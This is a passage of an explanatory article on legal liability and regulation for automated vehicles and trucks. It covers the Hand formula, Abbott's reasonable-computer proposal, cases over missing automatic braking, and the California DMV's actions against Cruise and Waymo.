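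The consumer-expectations test also becomes simpler, because everyone expects a driverless car to stop at a stop sign, while people can argue about what an owner should expect from a feature called Autopilot. Warnings matter less, because a pedestrian never receives any. The risk-utility test still requires an alternative design, usually a change to the software. The plaintiff may need the company's logs, code and simulations to show that the change would have prevented the crash.

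A plaintiff might avoid this by suing the fleet's operator for negligence, such as skipping sensor maintenance. A bolder approach is to treat the software as a driver and ask whether it drove as carefully as a reasonable person would. In 2018 a motorcyclist in San Francisco sued General Motors for negligence alone after a collision with one of its self-driving test cars, which had a backup driver aboard. The case settled, so the court never ruled on whether to judge a machine this way.

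Some of the blame can still fall on others. The victim may have crossed against a light, another motorist may have caused the crash, or a remote operator may have been steering. The fleet operator, software developer and vehicle maker may also blame each other. Injured people would then need to work out which company to sue, though those companies would at least have money or insurance.

### Where jurors put a machine's share of the blame

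A jury can't order software to pay, so any fault jurors would assign to the machine has to go to a person or a company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where that fault goes. Their experiment, published in November, concerned generative AI, which produces text, speech or computer actions. The 199 American participants each judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

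Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Among participants who passed the attention checks, 36 percent had blamed the AI at least once. They did so in 97 judgments, and in 71 of those (73 percent), some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim instead of the company.

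That count includes people who scaled up the three remaining shares in proportion. When the researchers allowed for this, they still found blame shifting toward the user or victim in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27 percent. One participant first assigned 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. With the AI removed, the victim's share rose to 25 percent and the company's fell to 30. In a state that reduces compensation in proportion to fault, this victim would recover $75,000 of a $100,000 loss instead of $90,000.

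In the last stage, the researchers told some participants about legal thresholds, such as the share of fault at which a victim recovers nothing, and showed them how their percentages would translate into money. Participants rarely moved their answers across a threshold. If real jurors behave the same way, a small shift of blame onto an injured person could eliminate the claim without the jury correcting for it.

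The study is weak evidence about vehicles. The participants read short descriptions online, didn't deliberate as a jury, and judged systems whose users had chosen what to do with them. A robotaxi passenger has usually done nothing to be blamed for, so people would be more likely to blame the pedestrian or a remote operator. Earlier experiments on driving had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues cite one by Awad and colleagues in which a human and an automated system shared the driving, and people blamed the system less when both made mistakes. They also cite one by Franklin and colleagues in which automated drivers received more blame than humans. The first resembles *Benavides*, where the jury assigned the driver twice Tesla's share of the blame. The second is closer to the case of a driverless car, and suggests that its maker may not get much sympathy.

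### Have lawsuits stopped a product?

It is hard to find a clear example of a company slowing or withdrawing an automated driving product because of lawsuits. In their brief, the business groups predict that companies will abandon safety features, but they don't name a company that has done so.

In January 2026, five months after the verdict, Tesla began removing the human monitors from its robotaxis, and it has sought approval for Full Self-Driving around the world. Its safety changes are easier to trace to regulators than to lawsuits. The suspension policy that might have stopped McGee was part of a recall that followed a NHTSA investigation. In April 2026, Tesla told investors that it had changed the cameras on older cars to address problems with poor visibility that NHTSA was investigating.

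Uber stopped testing in Arizona after Herzberg's death and resumed in Pittsburgh nine months later. No court had considered a claim when the pause began. Bad publicity and pressure from officials explain the pause at least as well as fear of having to pay damages. Cruise halted its driverless cars in 2023 after California suspended its permits.

Lawsuits may still have effects that are hard to see. A small developer that drops a project because it can't get insurance has little reason to announce it, and a product that never goes on sale has no crash record to study. Large companies can also try to change the law instead of changing their products. Electrek reports that one of Tesla's lobbying firms recently began working on liability for driver assistance in Florida, where a bill to limit makers' liability died in committee in March 2026.

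## When using a human worker could count as negligence

The plaintiffs in *Benavides* argued that software had failed. A plaintiff could also argue that an employer was negligent to give a job to a person when a machine would have done it more safely. The best precedent for this argument is a 1932 ruling about tugboats.

### The tugs without radios

In March 1928, the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale caught them off New Jersey the next day, and two barges sank. The crews had missed radio forecasts of stronger wind because the tugs' owner hadn't supplied receivers and the crews' own sets were broken. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs partly responsible for the losses, along with the barges, which had leaked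 and whose pumps had failed.

Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time. "One line alone did it," Hand wrote, in a passage that Whitney's *Case brief* reprints. But he refused to let an industry set its own standard of care, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Hand found the tugs unseaworthy under maritime law, but he reasoned from what a prudent owner would do, and lawyers cite that reasoning in negligence cases of every kind.

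The facts made this an easy case. A suitable receiver was cheap and fairly reliable. Four other tows had taken shelter at the breakwater, and at least three of their masters had received the forecast, so Hand had good evidence of what a radio would have changed. A radio would also have helped the tug's master without replacing anyone. A driverless truck, by contrast, is expensive, its effect on a particular crash is harder to prove, and it eliminates the driver's job. Still, a trucking company couldn't defend itself just by showing that its competitors use human drivers too.

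### The Hand formula

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it and *L* is the loss if the accident happens. If the precaution would reduce the probability of an accident without eliminating it, *P* is the size of the reduction.

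The precaution in that case was a human worker. In 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier. Hand decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and so had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The formula therefore doesn't favor machines, and it is negligent to leave out a person when a person is the cheaper way to prevent a loss.

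In automation, *B* is what the machine costs beyond what the employer already spends on a driver and vehicle. Suppose a truck has a 2 percent chance each year of a crash costing $1 million, and automation would reduce that chance to 0.5 percent. *P* × *L* is then 1.5 percent of $1 million, or $15,000. Keeping the driver is negligent if the automated truck costs $10,000 a year more to run, but not if it costs $20,000 more.

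The employer in the earlier example paid for only $6,000 of the same $15,000 in harm. That employer would automate voluntarily if the machine cost less than $6,000 extra, and would not be negligent for keeping the driver if it cost more than $15,000 extra. The threat of a negligence finding can change the decision only when the extra cost is between those two amounts. If driverless trucks become cheaper than human drivers even without counting accident costs, *B* is negative and keeping a human driver would be negligent if the truck were any safer, but by then most employers will have switched.

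The formula also has to take account of cheaper precautions. Suppose automatic braking costs $500 a year and prevents $6,000 of harm.

| Truck (invented figures, per year) | Extra cost | Expected crash cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver, ordinary brakes | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Human driver, automatic braking | $500 | $14,000 | $14,500 |
| No driver | $10,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |

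Once the truck has automatic braking, removing the driver costs another $9,500 but prevents only $9,000 more in harm. The company would therefore be negligent for lacking the brakes but not for employing the driver. Anyone who claims that using a human driver is unreasonable should have to make this comparison, because the cheaper equipment may provide much of the benefit.

### Abbott's reasonable computer

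Law professor Ryan Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, proposed going further than the Hand formula. Once computers are safer than people at a task and employers can practically use them, courts would compare a human's conduct with what a computer would have done. In his example, a driver is going 40 mph when a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead. The driver would be liable for hitting the child if the same car under software control would have stopped in about 100 feet, even if no human could have stopped in time.

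Courts already hold people to standards that they can't meet. In one old case that Abbott cites, a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing had to pay for running over a boy, because an ordinary driver could have stopped. Abbott would treat every human driver the way that court treated the 77-year-old. He argues that it makes no difference to the victim whether a person or a computer was driving.

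The plaintiff would have to show that automation was practicable. The ordinary human standard would still apply if no suitable machine existed, if the defendant couldn't get one, if it was prohibitively expensive, or if a regulation or some other overriding reason required using a person.

Employers could still hire anyone under the proposal, but they would pay more. Suppose a company's drivers have ten crashes in a year, six of them caused by careless driving. Today the company pays for those six. If software would have avoided nine of the ten, including those six, the company would pay for nine under the proposal. Careful human drivers would lose the legal advantage over machines that Talley described. Corner reports in *A reasonable robot in the eyes of the law* that Abbott concedes a human driver would almost always be liable.

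Abbott considered and rejected a simpler rule, under which the negligent act is the decision to use a human at all. Software might be ten times safer than people overall but only half as safe as people on ice. If a careful driver skids on black ice and hits someone, the driver is liable under the simpler rule, because choosing to drive was unreasonable on average, even though a person was the better choice on that road. Under Abbott's rule the driver is probably not liable, because the computer would have crashed too. Abbott also points out that automated cars may become safer than average drivers before they become safer than professional ones, which matters a lot to trucking companies.

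#### When makers would face only negligence

The other half of the proposal would relax manufacturers' liability. A manufacturer that proved its system was safer on average than a person would be liable only for negligence, and the court would examine how the machine behaved, not how the company designed it. Abbott illustrates this with cranes. If a human operator drops a steel frame on a passerby, the claim is for negligence, whereas the manufacturer is strictly liable if the crane tips over because of a flaw. Strict liability now also applies when a computer-operated crane drops the frame, but Abbott would apply negligence if the computer is safer on average than human operators.

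The maker would carry the burden of proof, and plaintiffs could challenge its figures. If a company had predicted one death per 200 million miles but the real rate was one per 50 million, it would again be strictly liable. Waymo could probably meet the test for injuries on the city streets where it operates. Aurora's first 100,000 driverless truck miles were far too few to meet it.

Abbott argues for easing makers' liability on the ground that replacing people can save more lives than improving machines. Suppose a human driver causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer causes one per billion. If each drives 10 billion miles, 110 people die. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total to 101 deaths, while replacing the human with a second, unimproved computer reduces it to 20.

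The arithmetic is right, but it's doubtful that the rule would speed up the replacement. In 2018 Abbott assumed that strict liability was easier to prove than negligence. By Corner's account, he later argued that product liability could be very hard and expensive to prove. The later view fits Bryant Walker Smith's data better, in which defendants won a larger share of motor vehicle product cases than of ordinary negligence cases. If victims only had to show that a driverless car ran a red light, more of them might sue and win. That may be good for victims, but makers would pay more.

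### Suits against vehicle makers

Abbott's standard is a proposal, not law. In the nearest real cases, plaintiffs sued manufacturers over vehicles that lacked collision avoidance or lane-keeping systems.

In July 2017, a truck driver for Indian Creek Express failed to stop for traffic at a Kansas construction zone and killed five people. The victims' families sued the truck's maker, Daimler, because forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had been optional extras when Indian Creek bought the truck in 2014. In *Butler v. Daimler Trucks North America, LLC* (Hartz, 2023), a federal appeals court upheld a judgment for Daimler that was entered without a trial. Kansas uses only the consumer-expectations test, and the court held that the ordinary consumer of a heavy truck was a licensed truck driver, who knew in 2014 that braking was the driver's job. Daimler also had no duty to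 warn a buyer who already knew about the systems and the danger of not stopping.

The people in the line of traffic had no say in how Indian Creek equipped its truck. Their families argued that the test should account for bystanders' safety, but raised the point too late for the court to consider it.

New Jersey's appeals court reached a similar result in January 2025 in *Berkoski v. Honda*, a case about a 2016 car that crossed the center line. The car lacked optional features that warn a driver who drifts out of the lane or steer the car back. According to Duane Morris' *New Jersey Superior Court Holds the Absence of Driver-Assist Systems Does Not* (2025), the court held that an otherwise safe car isn't defective just because it lacks them. The judges worried that the opposite ruling would force every buyer to pay for the features. Duane Morris also notes that the manufacturer won *Youngberg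 v. General Motors*, a federal case from Oklahoma about a van without automatic braking that hit a dump truck, which the Tenth Circuit (2023) heard on appeal.

A California appeals court disagreed in June 2025, in *Ortiz v. Daimler Truck North America LLC* (reproduced by FindLaw). A Daimler truck going more than 55 mph had hit Lupe Ortiz's car from behind at a red light, killing her and her passenger. Daimler had called its braking system "life-saving technology" and announced that it would become standard on this model, but still let buyers leave it out. The system's list price was $4,324, though a witness said Daimler actually charged about $2,000. Two experts testified that the system would have prevented the deaths.

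The court held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care in deciding whether to install such a system, and that a jury could find both the driver and the truck's design responsible. It didn't decide whether Daimler had been careless. Bowman and Brooke's *California Court of Appeal Rules Against Manufacturer on ADAS Claim* (2025) points out that a manufacturer could still win by showing that the missing system wouldn't have worked in the crash at issue.

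California's rules help explain the difference from Kansas. The Ortiz family relied on a risk-benefit test, under which the maker must justify its design once the plaintiff shows that it caused the harm. Leaving out a cheap, effective device is much harder to defend under that test than under one based on what truckers expected.

Daimler asked the California Supreme Court to review the decision. NAM (2025), the manufacturers' trade association, published an industry letter supporting the request. The letter warned that makers might sell only expensive models with every feature, or stop developing new ones. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that the appeals court had bypassed federal regulators, who were still studying the technology.

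In August 2026, the same supreme court rejected a related claim against Gilead, the maker of an HIV drug. The plaintiffs admitted that the drug they took was not defective but said Gilead should have brought out a safer one sooner. Groban (2026), in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, worried that juries would second-guess how companies allocate research money. A plaintiff suing an employer for using a human driver would make a similar argument, accepting that the driver was competent and careful but saying that something safer should have taken the driver's place.

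The drug ruling probably doesn't settle the question for trucks, however. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* stresses that the safer drug had not finished large-scale human testing or received federal approval, whereas Daimler's braking system was already on sale. By the same reasoning, a negligence claim based on a driverless truck is weak while the truck is still in development and stronger once any freight company can buy it.

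Daimler won a jury trial in May 2026 over a truck that had hit a woman, herself a truck driver, as she walked across a truck stop in Washington State. Her family argued that the truck should have had automatic braking for pedestrians. Shook, the law firm that defended Daimler, reports that the jury assigned no fault to the company, 85 percent to the driver and his employer, and 15 percent to the victim. The plaintiffs had asked for $60 million in compensation. The jury awarded $5.54 million, or about $4.7 million after subtracting the victim's share. Shook doesn't explain why the employer was at fault. Vicarious liability for the driver's negligence would be enough to explain it, so the verdict isn't evidence that a fleet can lose a case for choosing a truck without the braking system.

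### Suits against the fleet

A trucking company's liability for its choice of equipment is separate from the manufacturer's liability. A plaintiff suing the trucking company only has to prove that a reasonable company would have bought the safer truck, not that the one it bought was defective. A fact that helps the manufacturer can therefore hurt the trucking company. Daimler won the Kansas case partly because Indian Creek's owner, Donne Jefferson, knew about the braking system and turned it down.

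Jefferson had reasons that a jury might have accepted, though they were more persuasive in 2014 than they would be now. He had test-driven a truck with an early warning system and worried about false alarms. Sudden hard braking could make an 80,000-pound truck jackknife, especially in snow, and drivers might pay less attention if they trusted the technology. Under the Hand formula, these dangers count as part of the burden of taking the precaution, along with the purchase price.

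The best evidence on how well the systems work in trucks is IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020). It covered 62 carriers, about 2,000 crashes and more than 2 billion miles from 2017 to 2019, and compared trucks within the same companies.

| System | Reduction in all crashes | Reduction in rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Forward collision warning | 22% | 44% |
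| Automatic emergency braking | 12% | 41% |

It's odd that braking did no better than warnings, since most of the braking systems also gave warnings. IIHS suggests that the drivers or the systems may have differed. When equipped trucks did rear-end another vehicle, they had usually slowed by more than half before impact, so the systems probably made those crashes less severe.

A rough calculation with the 12 percent figure shows why declining the equipment is hard to defend. Crashes cost a large fleet about $14,300 per truck in 2025. If that cost fell in proportion to the number of crashes, automatic braking would save about $1,700 per truck each year. At the prices in the Ortiz case, it would pay for itself in between 14 months and two and a half years, before counting harm the company doesn't pay for.

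But these systems can prevent only a limited number of deaths. Of the 4,136 people killed in large-truck crashes in 2018, 119 died because a truck rear-ended a passenger vehicle. Preventing 41 percent of those deaths would save about 50 people a year.

Lockridge (2010), in *Safety Technologies & Lawsuits*, reported that Phillip Stanfield, a lawyer who defended trucking companies, predicted that collision avoidance technology could become "the standard of care". Stanfield estimated that a single death cost a company about $3 million, enough to equip 1,000 trucks at $3,000 each. Fleets that have the equipment can face liability too. In one of his cases, the driver had switched off the warning unit before hitting a pickup. Stanfield also warned that plaintiffs would use a system's records of hard braking against a company that had ignored them.

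Sixteen years later, even Suttner (2026), a plaintiffs' lawyer, makes the claim tentatively, writing in *Large Trucks, Crash Avoidance Technology, and the Safety Gap* that a fleet's decision not to use such systems "may warrant examination". Suttner cites a federal field study in which 151 equipped trucks covered more than 3 million miles without a rear-end collision, and calls this strong evidence of a potential benefit. The result isn't strong evidence, because it could easily be luck. At the crash rate in the IIHS data, trucks would have only about three reportable crashes of any kind over that distance.

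Plaintiffs also have little need for this kind of claim, because the employer is already liable for full compensation if a driver fails to brake. As with negligent hiring, the extra claim would mainly help them expose company records and justify punitive damages. Some companies also never chose to leave out the safety equipment. In the Ortiz case, a dealership ordered the truck without the braking system and later sold it to the trucking company, so the plaintiff would have to argue that the company should have bought a different truck.

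A federal rule would settle much of this for new trucks. NHTSA has adopted an automatic braking standard, but only for vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. In 2023 NHTSA and the federal trucking regulator proposed one for heavier vehicles, which Suttner reports was still not in force in July 2026. The European Union has required automatic braking on most new heavy trucks since 2013.

### From automatic brakes to empty cabs

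These cases all concerned equipment that helps a human driver. None held an employer negligent merely for using a person instead of full automation. A plaintiff making that broader claim would face several additional problems.

The claim that a company was negligent to use a human driver would matter most when the driver did nothing wrong, because vicarious liability already makes the company responsible when the driver is at fault. The first serious test is therefore likely to involve a sympathetic driver and a company with a good safety record. The plaintiff would also have to show that a driverless truck was available for that load, on that route and in that weather. For example, a driverless service between Dallas and Houston would not show that a company could have used one to haul steel through Ohio in January.

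The cost of switching to driverless trucks depends heavily on the driver's wages, which were about $67,000 a year per truck in ATRI's figures. A driverless service that charged less than this would look cheap, but a small company might have to scrap working trucks to use it, and the Hand formula should count that expense too. A company replacing a worn-out truck therefore has less excuse for still using a human driver than one that bought its trucks last year.

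The plaintiff would then need to prove that the machine would have prevented the crash, which in most civil cases means showing that this was more likely than not. Automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 41 percent in the IIHS study, so based on that average alone, it probably would not have prevented a given crash. A driverless truck that avoided 80 percent of crashes would meet the standard on average, but courts usually want evidence about the specific crash. In the truck stop case, Daimler presented tests showing that pedestrian braking would not have worked under the actual conditions. For full automation, the dispute would be over simulations. The developer would probably have the best ones, but it might not want to help a plaintiff sue its potential customers.

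Employers could also argue that using a qualified, rested driver is legal everywhere in the United States. Daimler made a similar argument about trucks without automatic braking. But compliance with regulations offers only limited protection here, as it does with other safety rules. Federal law sometimes bars state lawsuits altogether, which lawyers call preemption. The trial judge in the Kansas case rejected Daimler's preemption argument, and the appeals court didn't rule on it.

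The largest obstacle may be that judges won't want to declare a lawful occupation negligent. Ruling that a company should have used a driverless truck would expose most of the trucking industry to the same claim, and could put many drivers out of work without any legislature voting for it. The New Jersey judges were reluctant to make every car buyer pay for lane-keeping features, a far smaller imposition. Hand did condemn the practice of nearly all tug owners, but they needed only an inexpensive radio to fix it. In the barge case, he said only that somebody should have been aboard during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbor.

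Juries could raise the standard of care without any such ruling. They already decide whether a trucker reacted in time. As people get used to automated vehicles, which can't be distracted by a phone, jurors may expect more of human drivers, and employers would then pay for more crashes under the existing rules. This seems more likely to produce Abbott's result than an appeals court adopting a reasonable-computer standard.

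### Doctors and private motorists

Courts usually judge doctors by what other doctors do, so a hospital that ignores a better machine has more protection than the tug owners in Hand's case had. That protection can fail, as it did in *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 Washington case that Abbott cites. The court held that following eye specialists' normal practice didn't excuse a failure to test for glaucoma.

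Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that once software diagnoses patients better than doctors do, malpractice law will require doctors to use it. Unlike Abbott, they saw this as a danger. Doctors and machines make different mistakes, so they may at first do best together, but legal pressure could eventually leave the machine working alone. Later systems would then learn from records produced by other machines, and doctors would struggle to check them. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau proposed changing the standard of care to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

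This concern is weaker for driving. A crash is obvious, while a missed cancer can stay hidden for years, so people can judge a driving system by its results even if few of them still drive. Keeping a person involved can also make driving less safe, because a backup driver, unlike a hospital doctor, may have to react within two seconds. In the Tempe crash, the operator had stopped watching the road.

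The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard would go beyond lawsuits. They argued in 2017 that driving yourself should be illegal once driverless vehicles pose less risk to other people than human drivers do. They compared a human who drives after that point to a drunk robot. Julian Müller and Jan Gogoll disputed the case for a ban in 2020.

The comparison with drunk driving is powerful because the risk falls on people who never agreed to it, but it doesn't settle how much extra risk justifies a ban. Society lets people drive old cars and ride motorcycles, though safer vehicles exist. If human drivers with automatic braking caused one death per billion miles and machines caused half as many, banning human driving would prevent only one death for every 2 billion miles that people would otherwise have driven.

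Abbott would ban human driving only when machines are perhaps ten or a hundred times safer. Until then he prefers liability, because people who value driving could keep doing it and pay for the harm they cause. That argument works for a wealthy motorist with good insurance, but it works badly for a small trucking company with minimum cover, which couldn't pay for a serious crash.

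## Permits, recalls and orders to stop

California's regulators have halted all or part of two robotaxi services, taking three weeks in one case and six days in the other. Lawsuits appear to have stopped few, if any. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, regulates how companies build vehicles and what they must do about defects, while states license drivers and decide who may operate on their roads. An automated driving system is both equipment and a driver, so both federal and state regulators oversee it.

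### Federal certification and exemptions

No federal agency approves a new car before it goes on sale. NHTSA writes standards for equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, and manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles comply. None of these standards covers how well software drives. A company that adds sensors and a computer to an ordinary car, as Waymo has done, therefore needs no federal permission if the standard equipment still works.

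A vehicle without a brake pedal can't meet rules written for human drivers, so its maker needs an exemption. An ordinary exemption usually requires the maker to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies, and it covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. That limit is low for a robotaxi company, given that Waymo's fleet already had more than 3,800 cars in mid-2026.

Exemptions can also take years. General Motors applied for one in 2022 for the Origin, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals planned for its subsidiary Cruise. NHTSA still hadn't decided when GM shelved the vehicle in July 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty and the lower cost of using an ordinary car. This is better evidence of law holding back a product than anything in the lawsuits against Tesla, though cost mattered too.

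Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tried to avoid the wait by certifying in 2022 that its vehicle, which also has no steering wheel or pedals, met the federal standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry into that claim. The agency closed the inquiry in August 2025 by giving Zoox a different kind of exemption, for research and demonstrations, and Zoox had to stop claiming full compliance. Zoox has also sought an ordinary exemption to run a commercial service. Self-certification let Zoox build first but left it with the risk that NHTSA would disagree.

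### Crash reports, investigations and recalls

Once automated vehicles are on the road, NHTSA relies heavily on what companies report. Its standing order requires them to report serious crashes within five days. NHTSA's engineers may then open an investigation, ask the company for data and spend months or years deciding whether the vehicle has a safety defect. A manufacturer that finds a defect itself must notify NHTSA within five working days and fix the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses, but companies nearly always agree to one before that.

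A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, and the company that writes the update often runs the fleet too, so it doesn't have to persuade private owners to install it. The company can even finish the update before it files the recall. In November 2026, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars handled intersections where police direct traffic by hand, 13 days after it had finished updating them.

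A recall doesn't necessarily take a vehicle off the road, and the first repair may not work. NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether it did. It opened one in November over Waymo cars that kept passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the query covers nearly 3,000 cars and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

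### California's permits

States can act faster because they control permission to drive. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has the most detailed system, which it rewrote in April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its vehicles commercially (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Paid rides also need approval from the state's utilities commission.

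Each stage of testing requires 50,000 miles for a car, but that distance proves very little about safety. At the human injury rate in Waymo's benchmarks, ordinary drivers would cover it without an injury crash 83 percent of the time. The DMV therefore relies much more on the company's safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the description of that case.

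The permit covers particular roads, places and speeds. Under the deployment rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company needs fresh approval to drive on a new type of road, enter a new area or raise its top speed by more than 15 mph. The DMV can also withdraw part of this permission by reducing the fleet, limiting its hours, closing some roads to it or requiring a person in the car.

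Normally the DMV must give 30 days' notice. It can act immediately if the vehicles pose an "imminent hazard", if the company has misrepresented safety information, or if the vehicles have an open recall related to their driving system. The company can then ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The DMV's director runs the hearing or appoints someone from the department's staff to do so, so the company doesn't get an independent judge at this stage.

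| Control | Who acts | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Manufacturer | Before sale, without federal approval |
| Exemption from a vehicle standard | NHTSA | Sometimes years |
| Report of a serious crash | Company | Within five days |
| Defect investigation | NHTSA | Months or years |
| Recall | Usually the manufacturer | Notice within five working days of finding a defect |
| Ordinary restriction or suspension | California DMV | After 30 days' notice |
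| Emergency restriction or suspension | California DMV | Immediately |

Regulators also track smaller failures. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The deployment rules set no fine for a notice, so its main use is to help the DMV spot patterns of violations. Companies must also report every quarter on cars that became stuck, which should provide some of the information missing from crash statistics.

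### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise had held a California deployment permit since September 2021. By August 2023 it was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco at all hours. One of its cars then collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

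Cruise representatives met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said they showed a video ending at the first stop and didn't mention the dragging. Officials learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13.

Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play all of it for regulators, but that internet problems had probably prevented some from seeing it in full. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. But it found that employees knew about the dragging, the most important fact in the crash, and relied on the video to show it instead of telling regulators.

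Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, which is harder to excuse. The company later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24, 2023, because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The company could still test cars with a driver. Two days later, Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 of them to change how the software behaved after a crash. Cruise's chief executive resigned that month.

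Cruise never resumed driverless service for the public. In December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise was already losing large sums before the suspension, so the suspension doesn't fully explain GM's decision. But it set Cruise back more than a year while Waymo kept expanding, and it made a very expensive project much harder to defend.

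California's 2026 rules would make a similar omission harder. Companies must now give the DMV the full crash report they send to NHTSA, and the DMV can demand video and sensor data. The required data recorder must preserve at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but Cruise's car dragged the woman after the collision. The DMV can request footage from after a crash, though this recorder requirement doesn't oblige a company to save it.

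### Waymo's return to city streets

Waymo had offered freeway rides in Los Angeles since November 2025. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and within days SFist (2026) reported that the company had suspended freeway service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. The recall that followed covered more than 3,800 cars, according to ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure*. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* adds that cars had passed ramp closure signs and that this was the fleet's sixth recall.

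Waymo updated its software and returned to freeways in late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

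The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every California freeway on November 11, and the restriction became public six days later. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into places where people were working, according to a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. It said the incursions had continued despite restrictions and corrections after the May incidents.

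Waymo answered that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and, according to Potter, described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". That description isn't convincing, because the June recall followed at least 13 cases of cars entering freeway work zones, and there were three more after the fix. The lack of injuries is only modestly reassuring. Even if none of those 16 incursions hurt anyone, the chance of an injury each time could be as high as 17 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

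The order let Waymo keep carrying passengers on surface streets. To return to freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their approved conditions, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV will judge that evidence and has set no deadline for its decision.

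Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. On November 19 it filed the recall over hand-directed traffic and another over closed freeway lanes. The first followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signals, but then something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem when it announced the recalls on November 20. It had not announced a return to freeways by late November.

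California's rules make an open recall a ground for immediate suspension, so the DMV could apparently have responded to the closed-lane recall by taking the affected cars off all roads, including the surface streets where it was willing to let them drive. If the DMV used this power routinely, companies would have a reason to delay recalls until they had a remedy ready. Its restraint in this case therefore probably helps safety, as long as companies can count on it.

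### Why one order was narrower

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main incident | Car dragged an injured pedestrian | Cars repeatedly entered work zones |
| Time from incident to order | 22 days | 6 days |
| Banned in California | All driverless operation | Driverless operation on freeways |
| Stated reason | Unsafe cars and misrepresented information | Imminent hazard |
| Condition for return | Satisfy the DMV that the company had corrected the problems | Show safe responses to work zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations |
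| Company's wider response | Halted driverless cars nationwide | Halted freeway service nationwide |

The DMV acted faster against Waymo than it had against Cruise, although nobody had been injured in the Waymo case. It already knew about the May incidents and knew that an earlier correction had failed, whereas in the Cruise case it needed 11 days just to obtain the full video.

The breadth of each order also fits what had gone wrong. Waymo's known failures involved particular situations on freeways, so the DMV could remove the cars from those roads. Cruise's software fault was narrow too, and the company fixed it with a recall within weeks. But a company that misleads its regulator creates a much broader problem, which a software update can't fix, because the DMV relies on company data to decide whether the cars are safe anywhere.

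The 2026 rules also helped by spelling out the DMV's power to impose partial restrictions. In August 2023, the DMV had to ask Cruise to accept a smaller fleet. The change makes the permit system less risky for companies and their insurers, since a failure in one area is more likely to lead to a ban only in that area. A company that conceals a crash can still lose its entire permit.

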